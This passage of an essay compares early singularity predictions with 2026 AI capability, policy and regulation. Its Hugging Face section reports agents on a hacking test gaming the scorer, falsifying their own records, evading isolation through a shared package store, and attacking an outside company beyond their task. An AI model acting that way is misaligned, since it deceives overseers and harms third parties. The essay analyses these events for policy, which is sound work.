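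Kurzweil was more accurate about conversation. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a program, then decided which was human. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 about 73 per cent of the time when it had instructions to play a particular character. Kurzweil's bet on a harder test, in which each judge questions the machine for two hours, runs until 2029.

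The predicted date for machines surpassing people altogether is harder to judge, because they have become better than experts at some work but remain unreliable at other work. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that one of its models had outperformed every past applicant on a test the company gives to engineers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that AI more capable than everyone might be only one or two years away, which would be slightly earlier than Kurzweil's date. Amodei sells AI, so his forecast needs independent support. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, provided some that May, reporting that an Anthropic model could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. But most of METR's tasks involve software and have a clear measure of success, which much human work lacks.

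### Can individuals now do what states once did?

Joy's argument about small groups has influenced the current debate. Amodei quoted it at length and wrote that the *Wired* article profoundly affected him when it came out. But he thinks Joy was too pessimistic, and he rejects relinquishing whole areas of technology.

Amodei added that the danger had been small until now because the ability to release a plague and the wish to kill rarely occur in the same person. Someone with the ability probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas but failed to produce working anthrax or Ebola weapons, even though a member had trained in virology. An AI that could guide an unskilled person through each step would remove much of the protection that lack of skill provides.

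Some invented numbers show how much that could matter. Suppose one person in 10 million would release a deadly plague if they could, and one in 10,000 has the skill. About 800 of the world's 8 billion people would then have the motive. If skill and motive are unrelated, there is about an 8 per cent chance that at least one of them has the skill. If AI gave the skill to one person in ten, about 80 of those 800 would have it.

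The calculation treats skill as a matter of knowledge, but a would-be attacker also has to obtain materials and do delicate laboratory work. No publicly known attacker has used AI to kill people on this scale. Joy also did not foresee that people would mostly rent AI from a few companies, which can refuse dangerous requests. Amodei described filters that Anthropic uses to block them. Such filters cannot protect against a model that people download and run on their own computers, so Joy's claim becomes more plausible as free models improve.

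### Who owns the most powerful systems?

Hibbard predicted in 2003 that a wealthy and powerful institution would create the singularity, and that the singularity's values would reflect the institution's own. The first part looks right so far, given the cost of large training runs. An Nvidia H100 running at 40 per cent of its rated speed would need about 69 million hours to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At $2 an hour, a common rental price, a training run of this size costs about $140 million, excluding researchers' pay.

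Yudkowsky's lone hacker in a basement cannot afford that. But a little later he could afford to copy what the leaders did, because cheaper methods spread quickly. At the same hourly price, the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its 2024 model would have cost about $5.6 million. Wealthy institutions therefore own the most powerful systems at any given time, but other people get access to equally powerful ones a year or two later.

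Hibbard wanted a democratic government, under pressure from a public movement, to be in charge of AI. Private companies lead its development instead. It is hard to test whether their systems' values reflect the companies' own, partly because the companies do not fully control what their systems learn.

### Did a frightened public force regulation?

In another message from 2003, Hibbard expected many people to be frightened when machines surprised them with their intelligence. He thought politicians would then be no more likely to allow unregulated AI than unregulated nuclear power, and would only have to decide whether to regulate or prohibit it.

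Public alarm about AI had arrived by late 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that in one exit poll from the US midterm elections that November, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. However, the poll combined AI and data centres, and someone who objects to a data centre's demand for electricity may have no opinion on superintelligence.

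Regulation has been slower. The European Union and several American states have AI laws, but Keith (2026) reported on 2 December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the United States still had no comprehensive federal law. By then, four years had passed since ChatGPT surprised people.

This could change in 2027. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and many of them had promised to act on AI. But overriding a veto by President Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, which is 31 and 11 more than those seat counts.

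### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a program that works through a task in many steps, for example by running commands on a computer. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organization, investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives roughly this sequence:

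1. On 8 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of their ability to break into software. To pass, an agent had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that would prove it had got in. Some of the tasks were impossible, which nobody had intended.
2. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but they shared a store of software packages, and they found a way to leave messages for one another in it.
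3. About 1,200 agents used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had found a way to generate any flag without breaking into the target.
4. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the flag. They were wrong, but hundreds of them worked on ways to deceive the program, and some falsified parts of their own records.
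5. On 11 July they began attacking Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring program worked. About 700 took part. The attack wound down the next day, after many of the agents' runs had ended.

This is close to the problem Wiener described in 1960, when he imagined a machine trained on war games that wins on points but sacrifices the country. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' hacking skill, but the agents pursued the score. Vinge's doubts about confinement also look reasonable, since the agents got around their isolation by using the limited permissions they needed for installing software.

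The attack also supports Yudkowsky's reply to Hibbard that a machine might know what people meant and still pursue something else. METR found agents that recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined it anyway.

But OpenAI had told the agents to hack something, which made harmful behaviour unusually likely. The agents were working toward a passing score on a test, and nothing in METR's main findings suggests that they had a longer-term plan. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one people get. Whether that is right depends on how much more capable the next systems are. Yudkowsky and Bostrom feared machines that could stop people from shutting them down.

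### Compute thresholds

A *compute threshold* is an amount of computing power above which legal duties apply. Hibbard's threshold applied to a machine's speed, while the modern laws count total training operations, but both are based on the idea that officials can identify the most dangerous systems by the computing power behind them. There is no evidence that the people who wrote these laws had read his draft. They could easily have thought of the idea independently, because computing power is one of the few things anyone can measure before a model exists.

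The EU's AI Act has the most binding version of these proposals. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, although the developer can contest this. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

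California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and put their main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety plan and report serious incidents. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but had no product yet would be exempt from most of the duties. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of a training run.

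Hibbard's rule would have dictated an AI's goals, while the state laws let a company decide what its safety plan contains. Amodei, whose company supported both laws, defended this restraint by arguing that nobody yet knows how serious the risk from uncontrolled AI is. He warned that detailed rules could impose useless tests, waste time and provoke a backlash. He wanted companies to disclose what they find so that later laws could target proven risks. Yudkowsky had similarly argued in 2001 against writing an immature theory of safety into law, but he had opposed regulation altogether.

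The weakness of Amodei's approach is that somebody has to act on the disclosures. He wrote in January that strong evidence of danger should lead to equally strong rules. The Hugging Face attack in July was at least some evidence of danger, but by early December Congress had passed no new rules for the developers of such systems.

Federal opposition also makes the state laws less secure. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Two months later the White House told Utah's senate that a similar bill was "unfixable". The bill failed, even though a Republican had written it and a state House committee had passed it without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

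The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, also uses the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", which is much closer to the powers Hibbard wanted for regulators. The original bill would also have stopped states from adding their own duties on audits and incident reporting. In November Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the bill, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state laws and create a similar power to block models. Neither the bill nor the Senate draft has become law.

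### Protection for whistleblowers

Joy wanted scientists and engineers to report violations whatever the personal consequences. California's law reduces the risk of doing so. It requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report a catastrophic danger, and it forbids developers to punish employees who report one if their job includes assessing or managing such dangers. An engineer who came across a problem by accident might have to rely on the state's ordinary employment law.

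Utah's failed bill would have let whistleblowers sue. Scott Wiener, who wrote the California law as a state senator, won a seat in Congress in November and has proposed national protections.

### Controls on chips

Hibbard wanted to control chips because few companies could make them, and the United States has relied on the same fact to restrict China's access to advanced chips since 2022. Chinese companies commonly evaded the restrictions by renting restricted chips in other countries' data centres, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against this. The rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

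These controls are legally binding, but officials can approve exceptions. Lau and colleagues reported from licensing records that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had yet shipped. The government allowed Nvidia to sell chips including the H200, which alone reaches roughly Hibbard's limit for a whole machine.

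The purpose also differs. Hibbard's controls would have applied to everyone, so that nobody could build a powerful AI without an inspection. The American rules are mainly meant to preserve the country's lead, and an American company can buy as many chips as it can afford.

Amodei connected the two purposes by arguing that denying chips to authoritarian countries could give democracies a few years' lead, which they could use to build AI more carefully. This works only if companies in democracies use the time that way instead of racing one another, so he also wanted laws binding all of them. He admitted that American policymakers had largely rejected both export controls and regulation in the form Anthropic wanted.

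The Chip Security Act is a partial counterpart to Hibbard's proposal for a chip that would not work in an uncertified cluster. The bill would require a way to check where an exported chip is. Legislators hoped to attach language from this and other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Nvidia has said it will make some foreign cloud companies verify the location of its chips. Officials can use a chip's location to help catch smugglers, but they can't learn from it what the chip is being used for.

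### Outside audits and embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. The arrangement resembles Hibbard's plan to put inspectors inside design teams, but no law requires either company to keep its promise. In February, Anthropic had already withdrawn its promise to pause.

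METR's work at OpenAI gives an idea of what outsiders can do when a company invites them in. The three investigators spent six days on site and received more than a thousand unedited records of agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and estimated that its investigation used about $400,000 worth. The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

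OpenAI chose which dates and questions were in scope, and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the removals did not affect its conclusions. It also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators after future incidents had affected some of its judgement calls during drafting. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about that.

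Voluntary access has still given the public information it would not otherwise have. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models for a May 2026 report that documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for investigating the most serious incidents. Independent researchers would lead or review each investigation, run the models involved, and examine the training data for causes.

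The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits. Trahan's revision would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Good described such a process in 1965, and in 2009 the AAAI panel doubted that any existing project would lead to one.

### The United States and China

Good wanted to put the first ultraintelligent machine under the United Nations, and Hibbard wanted treaties and an inspectorate like the IAEA. The nearest equivalent in 2026 is a series of talks between the American and Chinese governments, which agreed in September to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for incidents.

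*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements of the talks. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing called them the "AI Dialogue". The two names are closer in meaning than they sound, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's account of the meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. At the Asia-Pacific summit there, Trump said the United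 States opposed global regulation that might hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Hibbard's treaties would have banned the military use of powerful learning machines. Requiring human involvement is much weaker, since an officer who spends ten seconds approving a computer's list of targets would meet the requirement.

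All of this resembles the Pugwash conferences that Joy admired more than it resembles the IAEA, except that the participants are officials. It includes no treaty with inspectors or penalties. A warning channel could still be valuable if agents like those in the July incident attacked a Chinese company and Beijing mistook them for an American weapon.

### Calls for a slowdown or a ban

Joy was nearly alone in his view on the Stanford stage in 2000. In October 2025, Hinton and Bengio were among those who signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and strong public support for building it. In July 2026, an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* added to the calls for a slowdown, though neither document is binding.

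Amodei's position changed during the year. In January he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because other companies and authoritarian countries would carry on, and he hoped for only a slight moderation. In September, in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", he called for coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. He still did not support relinquishment, but the head of a leading AI company was now publicly asking for a slower pace. Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing.

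Some legislators want to go further. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress created a federal safety agency. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, planned a bill against models that can improve themselves, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorized systems. Both would be binding if enacted, but neither had passed by December.

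These proposals resemble Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment more than the broad kind he accused Joy of wanting. They would forbid a particular kind of machine and leave existing chatbots and medical software alone. Neither man proposed such a narrow rule for AI in 2000.

It is hard to define which systems to ban. Crowell & Moring list several of the criteria in the Sanders bill, including the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission, and to keep operating when a person tries to shut it down. Programs that help engineers write code arguably meet the first already, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face met the second. If meeting one criterion is enough, the bill would ban systems that companies were already using in 2026. But if a system has to meet them all, regulators might not be able to forbid its release until it had resisted being shut down.
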